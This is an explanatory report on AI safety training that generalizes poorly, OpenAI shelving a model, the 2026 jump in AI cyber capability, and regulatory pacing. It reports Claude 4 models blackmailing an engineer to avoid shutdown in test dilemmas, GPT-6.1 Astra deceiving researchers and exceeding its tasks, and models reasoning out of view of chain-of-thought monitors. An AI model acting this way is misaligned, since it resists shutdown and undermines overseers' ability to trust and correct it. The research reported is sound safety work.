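OpenAI's replay tested whether the safeguards would catch old failures. It is harder to tell whether a fix also prevents failures nobody has seen. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, using a fault the company had found in its Claude 4 models. In fictional dilemmas, the models sometimes did things like blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

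The cause shows how an old lesson can fail. Nearly all of Anthropic's safety training at the time consisted of ordinary chats, which was enough while people mostly chatted with the models. Although nobody had weakened this training, it was no longer enough once the models began to use tools and act on their own.

Kutasov and colleagues gave versions of Claude Sonnet 4 various kinds of extra training, then tested them on three sets of dilemmas in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Anthropic finished the model's main training before publishing the dilemmas, so the model could not have learned about them during that training.

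| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehavior in the dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with the AI explaining its values | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More of those explained examples | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | about 1% or less |

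The second row is surprising because every example showed an AI turning down a temptation very like those in the test, yet the model still gave in about two-thirds as often as before. Examples that also gave the AI's reasons for refusing worked much better.

The advice in the last row least resembled the test, since the user faced the dilemma and the AI only talked about it. It matched the best result with about one twenty-eighth as much text. The quality of the reasoning seems to have mattered a lot. The rate was 19% when Kutasov and colleagues left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave).

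The more important difference appeared in separate automated audits, where training on cases like those in the test did not reduce misbehavior, while the model trained on advice did best on the overall measure of misbehavior. Kutasov and colleagues warn that the narrow fix can leave a developer worse informed. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of all difficult situations, including the ones in the test. Narrow training lowers the rate to 1% in the test but leaves it at 20% elsewhere. The test result, which used to be roughly accurate for difficult situations in general, now understates how often the model misbehaves in them, perhaps just as the developer is deciding whether to let the model act with less supervision.

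Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on artificial dilemmas, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in testing. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained with broader methods.

These results support teaching a model reasons as well as correct behavior, but they don't establish that teaching reasons will still work on a far more capable model. Most of the experiments used small or medium-sized models, and Kutasov and colleagues say the methods might become less effective as capabilities grow. Anthropic has used these methods on every production model since Opus 4.5 and has seen improvements, but it also improved other parts of its training in the same period.

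*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports more encouraging evidence. AI agents devised training methods against ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test that the agents had not trained against, in longer audit conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Since each training run took about half an hour, such agents could considerably shorten a developer's response time. But the agents started from faults that already had public tests. Someone first has to notice a new kind of failure and work out how to measure it, as OpenAI's staff had to with the long-running model.

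The same safety training can also have different effects on different models. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports that two models given identical alignment training ended up with different values because they had earlier been trained on different documents about how they were supposed to behave. A developer that reuses last year's safety training on a new model therefore can't assume it will get the same result.

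In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is a less optimistic view than the experiments on advice might suggest. He wrote this in December, a year after Anthropic began using the broader methods, so his assessment deserves more weight on how training has worked in practice. It suggests that developers have not yet found a kind of training that reliably carries over, which is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some kinds carry over much better than others.

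Lindsey describes a related problem with monitoring. Developers often check for problems by reading the reasoning a model writes as it works. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Such a monitor can therefore get worse from one release to the next even if nobody changes it. Lindsey's team is working on tools that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

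Evan Hubinger, also of Anthropic, thinks most current models are pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones (evhub, 2025, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*). These views are consistent if fixes for today's failures carry over only partly.

### What a developer can do before release

When a fix does not carry over, a developer can still decide not to release the model. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). The company had planned to launch it in October and expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially in working without human help. But in internal tests the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1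 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

This time the tests before release caught the problem. The long-running model's failures had also involved unwanted actions in pursuit of a task, so the tests OpenAI built afterwards may have helped, though this is only a guess. But GPT-6 Astra had been good enough to release, and the model meant to follow it within weeks was not. OpenAI may have learned from one model what to look for in the next without learning how to prevent the fault.

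The schedule also left little time to learn from each release. Gangwar notes that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra early in September and two more GPT-6 models later that month, with GPT-6.1 Astra due in October. A developer that took nine weeks to find and fix a fault, as the invented bank did, could release a successor before it had finished learning from the original. For iterative deployment to work, the gaps between releases must be at least as long as the developer's response time, or the developer must be willing to delay the next release.

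The bank could not have made OpenAI's decision, because it had no access to GPT-6.1 Astra. If OpenAI had released the model, the bank's first evidence would have come from its own trials or customers. It could then have declined the update, if its contract allowed, or revoked the chatbot's permission to change accounts. Neither step would have protected its phone line from a fraudster using the same model. OpenAI's decision to withhold the model also does not stop a fraudster from using another company's model.

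## How did banks, regulators and security teams cope with the 2026 jump in cyber capability?

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it rated above all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting security flaws. Anthropic withheld the model because it was too good at breaking into software, five months before OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for misbehaving in tests. Banks and regulators had no say in the timing of the announcement, so they had to respond with their existing security practices and whatever they could add quickly.

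### A restricted release

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company restricted access to the model instead of releasing it to everyone. Anthropic gave access to 11 launch partners, including Microsoft, Apple, Google, the Linux Foundation and one bank, JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. They were to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in widely used open-source software before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

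Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the model's skill at turning flaws into complete attacks was one of the main reasons for this caution. In the model's system card, Anthropic described a "striking leap" over its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI, the British institute that had been measuring cyber capability doubling every few months, was more restrained, calling Mythos Preview "a step up" in a field that was already improving rapidly, according to OODA Loop's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

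### Counting the flaws

Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's makers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. That number drew the most attention, but Anthropic described only a few of the flaws. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The makers had already fixed both.

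For many of the others, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. When the company later releases the document, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the text hasn't changed. This is a sensible way to keep unrepaired flaws secret, but outsiders can't use a hash to check whether a flaw is serious or real. The website Tech Jack Solutions complained that until Anthropic delivered the public report it had promised within 90 days, every claim about the model rested on the company's own documents and a few statements from partners. The announcement was also imprecise about what it counted, mentioning thousands of "high-severity" flaws in one place and thousands of unknown flaws, "many of them critical", in another.

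The complaint was fair in April, when the main evidence of the model's power came from the company selling it. By autumn there was evidence from other sources. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in November that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in the previous month (Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). These figures make Anthropic's count more believable, though they don't show which model found the flaws or how many an attacker could have used.

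### What was in place before April

The NCSC had already warned of this danger in a forecast for the period to 2027, which organizations that made no forecasts of their own could have read for free. The NCSC thought it highly likely that the most significant change would come from AI that helps people find flaws and build attacks, and almost certain that AI tools would increase attacks on systems without the latest fixes.

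The best evidence on financial regulators comes from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), published three weeks after the Mythos announcement. It is based on a survey of 352 financial firms, 146 AI vendors and 130 central banks and other financial authorities, conducted between October 2025 and January 2026. Only 24% of the authorities collected data on the industry's use of AI, and 43% had no plans to start within two years, according to Reuters' *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns* (2026).

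The gap was real, but it mattered less to the Mythos problem than the timing suggested. From data on AI use, a regulator could learn which banks had adopted AI, and perhaps that many of them relied on the same supplier. After April 7, regulators more urgently needed to know which banks were running unpatched software, a problem a bank can have without using any AI. The survey also has little bearing on the United States, since only two of the 130 authorities operated in North America. Participation was voluntary, and the Centre warns that institutions more engaged with AI may have been more likely to reply.

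The respondents did know about the threat. When the Centre asked about the main risks of AI, 57% of authorities and 50% of financial firms chose hostile uses of AI in cyberattacks. Some 44% of all respondents also expected artificial general intelligence, which the Centre defined as parity with humans on all tasks, by 2030. Only 9% counted its arrival among their priority risks, which placed it 21st out of 22. These answers can be consistent, since people may expect something by 2030 and still worry about other things first. But many of these organizations evidently had a forecast of artificial general intelligence, and it had not led them to make its arrival a priority.

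Banks were also subject to rules on operational resilience. In the European Union, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has required them since January 2025 to test their systems, report serious incidents and manage their dependence on technology suppliers. British regulators require each bank to identify its most important services and to set a limit on how long each can be out of action. A bank with a one-day limit for payments must be able to restore them within a day, whether the cause is a flood, a faulty update or an attack by an AI agent.

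### Warnings, patches and early access

Finance officials called bank chiefs to urgent meetings about the model. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that the chair of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators for the G20 countries, was among the authorities who raised concerns about AI and cyber risk. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform both attack and defense, and said "the timeline is not years, it is months."

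Warnings like these can speed up parts of a response. A chief executive who has just met with the finance ministry could get a problem to the right team in about a day, and later get the fix approved in about a day. But a meeting doesn't speed up the measuring, fixing and testing, which took five of the nine weeks in the invented bank's refund case.

Security teams mostly relied on existing practice to fix software weaknesses. Software makers issued patches at record rates, and their customers had to install them through the procedures they already used. In June, Britain's data protection regulator published five steps against AI-powered attacks, which the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) summarized. The steps, which a security manager could have recommended ten years earlier, include watching for unusual logins and data transfers, scanning regularly for weaknesses, and testing an incident response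 plan. The firm adds that staff should keep a copy of the plan offline, since an attacker may lock the computer that holds it.

Early access gave Project Glasswing's participants a chance to repair flaws before attackers knew about them, which ordinary practice couldn't do. Banks outside the project also benefited when Microsoft or the Linux developers fixed a product the banks used, as long as they installed the fix, but they got no such help with software they had written themselves. The damage the project prevented is hard to estimate because nobody can count the attacks that a repaired flaw would have allowed. In October, six months after the first announcement, Anthropic widened its program for security professionals, who could apply for one of three levels of access to its most capable models.

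### Improvised controls in the United States

The US government's response was much less orderly. A June executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought the order laid the basis for a workable system but should have made the framework mandatory. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objected that the order relied on broad executive discretion and tried to bypass ordinary rulemaking.

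On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which stayed unavailable until July 1. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The order had disclaimed any licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article for the legal publication Lawfare, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system.

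The Commerce Department acted about nine weeks after the Mythos announcement, which is very quick for a government. A new law could have taken years. The department already had the legal power to control exports, although it was using that power in a new way. Evidently, a regulator with broad powers can respond to a capability it never planned for.

Nobody outside the government could tell what the rules were. In October, Conner reported that the framework was still unpublished, so it was unclear which models it covered. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had sued in September to obtain it (Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). By late June, some people in the technology industry, which had backed the administration for its light regulation, missed the previous president's approach, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond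 to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). A bank that had built its security checks around one of the withdrawn models would have had to manage without it for 19 days.

### Other models catch up

Restricting one model helps only until other models can do the same things. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* reported that it still couldn't reliably attack hardened networks without human help. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then completed the same simulation in some of its attempts.

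AISI spent five months building a harder test called Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. The network has stronger security, and AISI did not plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two models beat the test the first time AISI used it. The table combines figures from Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) and KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

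| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The results went from no successes to success on every attempt in only a few months. As with the ten-step fraud discussed earlier, counting only complete break-ins makes progress look more sudden than it was.

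Real attackers would have had a harder time in several respects. AISI switched off the safeguards that OpenAI builds into its public models, and nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network was small and had no cloud services, unlike those of most companies. But Zorz notes that AISI thought better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve the results. The NCSC warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization today, but considered it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks, especially those that fall short of its security standards.

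Openly released models trail the best ones by about four to six months, so the NCSC expects them to reach similar ability during 2027. Withholding access to models will then no longer contain this level of capability. Khawam (2026) makes a similar point about export controls in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. They can still work after a developer publishes a model's weights, but only at the right chokepoints. The restrictions on Mythos Preview gave defenders perhaps a year, which is plenty of time to install patches but far too little to replace an old payment system.

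### The autumn attacks

Attackers were using AI before open models caught up. On November 24, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. Criminals were running software meant for authorized security testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency's judgment that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The AI agents were faster, cheaper and more thorough than human attackers, but their activity was conspicuous enough that a defender who was watching could easily detect it. The NCSC concluded that established good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

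This is strong support for present-focused mitigation from an agency that handles real incidents, but the agency can judge only the attacks it has seen, and it is most likely to see the noisy ones. "Good practice" is also a demanding standard. A week later, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) called for action from all organizations. KBY Technologies reports that the agency wanted them to patch internet-facing systems within hours rather than days, and considered any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier probably out of date. By that standard, an organization that had done everything in its 2025 plan could still have fallen short.

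Figures from Japan show what happened where many organizations fell short. *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026), a table from the country's data protection regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, lists the reports the regulator received of recent personal data leaks through unauthorized access. The daily averages below are calculated from the table's monthly totals.

| Month in 2026 | Reports received | Average per day |
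|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 |
| October 1–16 | 830 | 51.9 |

The average number of reports a day rose about fivefold from September to early October. Someone who had followed the counts all summer would have seen a steady increase and probably expected 12 or 13 reports a day. Incident monitoring gave a mild warning that reports would rise, but almost none of how much.

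The figures are preliminary and go by the date of the report, which may be later than the attack. If a contractor loses a client's data, both may report it, so one break-in at a large contractor could add many reports. The figures also exclude finance and telecommunications companies, which report elsewhere, so they don't show how Japanese banks fared. The regulator doesn't mention AI, but *Double Trouble* (2026), by the staff of Nippon.com, says attackers used AI tools in many of the attacks. Sim and Teo (2026), in *Millions of personal records in Japan, South Korea exposed*, describe a similar wave in South Korea during the same weeks. Double counting might explain part of the fivefold rise, but it is unlikely to explain most of it.

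Leaks reported in Japan since April affected a cumulative total of about 260 million people, roughly twice the country's population, because many people were counted more than once. Japan's ruling party spoke of "a state of emergency in cyber space" (Stanciuc, *Japan steps up warnings as cyberattacks expose millions of records*, 2026). At the end of October the government was still promising to draw up emergency measures, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). By then Sony Life Insurance, the retailer Don Quijote and All Nippon Airways had reported possible leaks within a few days of one another.

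There were signs of weakness before the wave. From April to June, the regulator gave guidance or advice in 141 cases, some involving poor technical safeguards that had left systems open to attack through flaws in remote-access software (MLex's *Japan sees rise in data-breach notifications in April-June, PPC says* (2026)). That fits the British view that attackers were exploiting familiar faults. The Japanese language had also protected companies because foreign hackers found it difficult, but AI removed that difficulty (News On Japan's *AI Breaks Japan's Language Barrier, Fueling Rise in Cyberattacks*). No company would have listed the language as a security control, so no audit would have detected the loss of that protection.

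### Sufficient in principle, too slow in practice

The British and Japanese reports are compatible. A security measure can stop every attack it meets and still not protect organizations that never adopted it, or those that adopted it but overlooked another way into their systems.

Suppose the invented bank has 400 systems connected to the internet and looks after 396 of them perfectly. A human attacker who has time to examine 20, chosen at random, has about a 19% chance of finding at least one of the four neglected ones. An AI agent that examines all 400 will find all four. The 99% coverage that used to give decent protection now gives very little against anyone who can afford to run the agent, even though the bank's defenses are no worse and the agent uses no technique the human lacked.

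Speed matters in a similar way. Suppose the bank installs each patch 14 days after its release, and attackers used to need 30 days to work out from the patch how to attack systems without it. The bank had 16 days to spare. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the bank is exposed for 13 days per patch, even though its procedure hasn't changed and the patches still work once installed.

The noise an attack makes helps a bank only if its staff are monitoring alerts. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours to beat Zero Energy. At that speed, an attack that began at 6 p.m. on Friday would be over by 9:30 a.m. on Saturday. Security staff working overnight could stop it, but a bank that didn't read its alerts until Monday would learn about it two days late.

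Banks have good reason not to patch everything within hours, because a faulty patch can stop payments just as an attack can. Staff test each patch first, and they now have hundreds to test at a time. AI could help with the testing, but Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers do. An attacker loses little if their agent crashes a bank's server, but a bank's own agent could cause the kind of outage it was meant to prevent by wrongly shutting down the card network.

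The timing suggests that many organizations could have done more. About five months passed between the Mythos announcement and the rise in attacks that the NCSC dates to September. A bank that could close its gaps in nine weeks would not have faced a capability jump if it had started in the spring. But there was little visible harm to prompt organizations to act. On November 3, the NCSC said that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the flood of newly discovered flaws. Three weeks later, it reported the increase in AI-driven attacks. The two statements may concern different things, since the autumn attackers mostly used old weaknesses, but any organization that waited for official confirmation of harm would have waited until the attacks were well under way.

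Other organizations could not have closed their gaps in five months. "For decades we have collectively got away with tech on the cheap," Horne said, as quoted in *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026). The savings left companies with old systems that nobody can patch or monitor. The NCSC advises companies to disconnect such systems from the internet or replace them, and to assume in the meantime that an attacker may already be inside. Replacing a bank's core systems can take years, so a bank that began on April 7 would still have been running the old ones in October.

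## When has incremental regulation kept pace with technology, and when has it failed?

Technology tends to change faster than the laws and institutions that govern it, which scholars call the pacing problem. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) collects essays on it. According to the book's introduction, the legal scholar Gary Marchant attributes the problem to two causes. Legislatures write laws as if technology will stand still, and legislatures, agencies and courts have all become slower to act in recent decades.

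One of his examples is US law on ozone pollution. Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency to update its ozone limit periodically, but in the same statute it wrote clean-up requirements that fitted only the existing limit. Enforcing them unchanged after an update would have been absurd. Congress could have avoided this mistake without forecasting anything, because it had ordered the updates itself.

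Marchant mostly proposes ways to speed up incremental regulation, such as quicker rulemaking, mandatory reviews, and sunset clauses, under which a law expires unless the legislature renews it. He also suggests rules that state principles instead of detailed requirements.

*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) defines the pacing problem as a "structural inability" of legal institutions to keep up with technology. That definition is too strong, because some institutions have kept up. Each of the cases below went well or badly for a different reason.

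### Drug lists

Britain's Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 bans drugs by listing them, singly or in chemical families. In 2009 a stimulant called mephedrone, which wasn't on the list, became popular with young people who bought it legally online and in shops. The government banned it in April 2010, and sellers switched to a related stimulant, naphyrone, which the government banned that July. The European Union's drug monitoring agency recorded 24 new substances of this kind in 2009 and 101 in 2014. From 2011, British ministers could ban a substance for a year while experts studied it, but they still had to identify it first.

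In May 2016 Britain stopped relying on the list alone. The Psychoactive Substances Act made it a crime to supply almost anything that alters a person's mental state, with exemptions for alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, food and medicines. A 2018 Home Office review found that more than 300 shops had closed or stopped selling the drugs, and that the share of people aged 16 to 24 in England and Wales who had used them in the past year had fallen from 2.6% to 1.2%. But street dealers took over much of the trade, and use continued among prisoners and homeless people. Official statistics for England and Wales show that deaths involving the drugs fell from 123 in 2016 to 61 in 2017, then rose to 125 in 2018. The ban clearly ended open sale, but there is little sign that it reduced deaths for long.

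The United States tried a narrower ban on a whole class of drugs after chemists began altering fentanyl, a powerful opioid, to make versions that were not yet illegal. In February 2018 the Drug Enforcement Administration temporarily banned all substances chemically related to fentanyl in specified ways. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs, found that law enforcement encountered the newly covered versions 7,058 times in 2016 and 2017 and 787 times in 2018 and 2019. China banned the class in May 2019, which may explain part of the drop.

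The class-wide ban worked well against new versions of fentanyl, but it could do nothing about fentanyl itself, which was already illegal without a prescription. Annual US deaths involving synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl, rose from about 28,000 in 2017 to more than 70,000 in 2021. The ban also didn't cover the nitazenes, another family of opioids that began to spread.

The invented bank could repeat the mistake made with the drug lists. If its software blocks recordings from twelve known voice-cloning tools, a fraudster can use a thirteenth. A rule against moving money on the strength of a voice alone would apply whichever tool the fraudster used. Like the dealers, though, the fraudster may then switch to another method, such as stealing the codes the bank sends to customers' phones.

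### The ancestry of a hip implant

Drug sellers had to keep inventing substances that the law didn't cover. Makers of medical devices could instead get new products onto the US market by arguing that the products were similar to older ones.

In the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, Congress sorted devices into three classes by risk and created a route to market called 510(k). Class III, the riskiest, was supposed to go through premarket approval, the only route that requires clinical data. But many such devices were already on sale, so Congress temporarily let class III devices use 510(k), which is easier. A manufacturer using it has to show only that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to an earlier one, known as a predicate. In 1990 Congress told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to set a schedule for ending the exception. In December 2012, 19 types of class III device could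 still use 510(k).

One of them was the metal-on-metal hip, in which a metal ball moves in a metal socket. The FDA cleared one model, DePuy's ASR XL, in July 2008 without a clinical study. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced its predicates and found 95 earlier devices going back more than five decades. The chain ended with three hips from before 1976. Manufacturers had discontinued all three long before 2008 because patients needed repeat surgery much more often than with other hips, according to RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013).

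A single comparison could mislead too. The ASR XL's surface, metal-on-metal joint and large ball each resembled those of earlier devices, but no earlier device had combined all three. Ardaugh and colleagues call this a "split predicate". A bank could similarly compare a new AI agent's conversation to the old chatbot's, its account access to the mobile app's, and its overnight operation to a cash machine's. Each comparison would be fair, but the bank would never before have had a system that a stranger could persuade to move money overnight.

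The harm appeared quickly in the data. Australia's national register of joint replacements reported a high rate of repeat surgery in September 2008, two months after the FDA's clearance. In 2010 the register for England and Wales put the rate at about 13% within five years, more than four times the average for all hip replacements. DePuy withdrew the device in Australia in 2009, citing "declining demand", and worldwide in 2010. Monitoring detected the problem, but it took about two years to remove the device from every market.

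Metal-on-metal hip implants as a class harmed many patients. *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (Rising, Reynolds and Sedrakyan, 2012) reports that more than 500,000 American patients received them and that one type failed in nearly half of cases within six years. Only another operation can undo a bad implant. Rita Redberg warned that such operations can leave some patients needing walkers or wheelchairs and that a few may die (UCSF, *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients*, 2013).

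The FDA proposed in January 2013 to require premarket approval for all metal-on-metal total hips, and the requirement took effect in May 2016, according to the FDA's *Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants*. That was 26 years after Congress's instruction and 40 years after the supposedly temporary exception. The agency was only partly to blame for the delay. Jeffrey Shuren, who ran its device center, said in 2012 that the law obliged it to accept an eligible older device as a predicate unless the FDA or a court had ordered it off the market. A manufacturer's voluntary recall didn't disqualify the device.

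AI developers face a similar temptation when they judge each model by how much riskier it is than the last. The comparison is useful only if someone has checked that an earlier model was safe and the models' uses haven't changed much since.

### Derivatives

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or whether a borrower repays a loan. Companies trade some derivatives on public exchanges and negotiate others privately, or "over the counter". In May 1998 Brooksley Born, who chaired the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published a concept release about the privately negotiated ones. She asked, without proposing new rules, whether dealers should have to report their trades, hold more capital or settle through a clearing house, which stands between the two sides and collects collateral from both.

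The Treasury secretary and the heads of the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission objected the same day. They feared that just asking the questions would cast doubt on whether existing contracts were enforceable. The market was by then so large that such doubt could have done harm, which made their argument a serious one and also a good example of entrenchment. In September the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed, and 14 banks and securities firms put in $3.6 billion to rescue it. Congress responded the next month by temporarily barring the CFTC from making new rules for these contracts. In December 2000 it passed the Commodity Futures Modernization Act, which exempted most of them from regulation.

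The face value of privately traded derivatives grew from $95 trillion at the end of 2000 to $673 trillion in June 2008. Face value greatly overstates the money at risk, but regulators had little idea who owed what to whom. The insurer AIG had promised to compensate banks if mortgage investments failed, and when they did, it couldn't post the collateral it owed. In September 2008 the Federal Reserve lent AIG $85 billion to prevent its collapse. Congress responded in July 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act, which required clearing and reporting for many of these derivatives.

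The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission later called the 2000 act "a key turning point" on the way to the crisis, though four of its ten members dissented from the report and put more weight on other causes. It is hard to know what Born's inquiry would have led to, since contracts like AIG's were still rare in 1998. But she didn't need to foresee AIG to ask for trade reports, which would have helped regulators in almost any crisis involving these contracts. The CFTC failed to keep pace because Congress took away its power to act on a warning it already had.

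### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 to regulate AI according to how it is used. The Act would ban a few practices, put strict requirements on high-risk ones, and require disclosure for others. For example, a bank's credit-scoring system would be high-risk, while an ordinary customer-service chatbot would mainly have to tell people that they were talking to a machine.

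ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, 19 months after the proposal. It was hard to fit into a law that regulated AI by use, because the same model could write a poem, screen job applicants or give medical advice. The EU's governments and Parliament made several changes, including adding a separate chapter on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament research service's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Developers must document these models, and developers of the most powerful ones must also assess and reduce serious risks. The final text presumes that a model is in the most powerful group if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations.

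The Act became law in August 2024, and its duties for model developers began to apply a year later. By the standard used for the bank, the EU took 32 months to respond to ChatGPT, or 44 if measured to the date when the Commission could fine a developer. In the meantime, developers had released reasoning models, whose gains a training-compute threshold can miss. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law and can place a model in the higher group on other grounds.

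The rest of the timetable has slipped:

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | Bans on the most harmful practices |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models, without fines |
| August 2, 2026 | Most other rules, with enforcement |
| December 2, 2026 | Bans added in 2026, and marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market |
| December 2, 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring |
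| August 2, 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws cover |

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk uses were due to apply in August 2026. They depend on technical standards that tell companies how to comply, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Partly for this reason, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules. The Commission had proposed the wider package in November 2025, and the amendment entered into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the original deadline (White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The standards bodies published one standard in October 2026 and were still working on the others.

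The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance*, written before the amendment, predicted that the Act would be difficult to amend. The amendment took about eight months, compared with more than three years for the original Act. But at the fastest rate that Britain's AI Security Institute estimated, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete would more than triple in that time. The amendment also postponed duties, which is easier than imposing them, so its speed may be a poor guide to how quickly the EU could tighten the Act after a capability jump.

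The amendment did tighten the law in one respect, by banning AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or fake nude images of real people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for this purpose, and any system that foreseeably produces such images if its provider lacks reasonable safeguards. Providers must match the state of the art in safeguards, so their duty grows as the technology improves, without further amendments. The rule is well designed, but it came only after apps that make fake nudes had spread widely since 2024 and hurt many people.

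The European Union's amendment also contains an exception similar to the one for the hip implants. A company that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the new rules apply may keep selling that type and model without meeting them. Unlike the 510(k) exception, this one ends when the company significantly changes the design. Regulators will have to decide whether a bank's credit-scoring system has changed significantly when a supplier replaces only the model inside it.

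People disagree about what the episode reveals. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, and she calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they allowed more time without fixing that. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, surveyed 29 European experts in 2024, when the Act was about to become law. The experts largely agreed that the Act's ability to last would depend more on implementation and enforcement than on its scope or technical detail. The panel was small and included few people from industry, but the missed standards support its view, because even a rule that anticipates technology perfectly can fail to protect anyone if nobody has written the instructions for following it.

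### Gains outside the model

The chapter on models filled the gap that ChatGPT had exposed. But in 2026 Goemans and colleagues argued that rules for models work best if a developer can discover what its model can do before releasing it, and that this becomes harder as more capability comes from what other people add afterwards.

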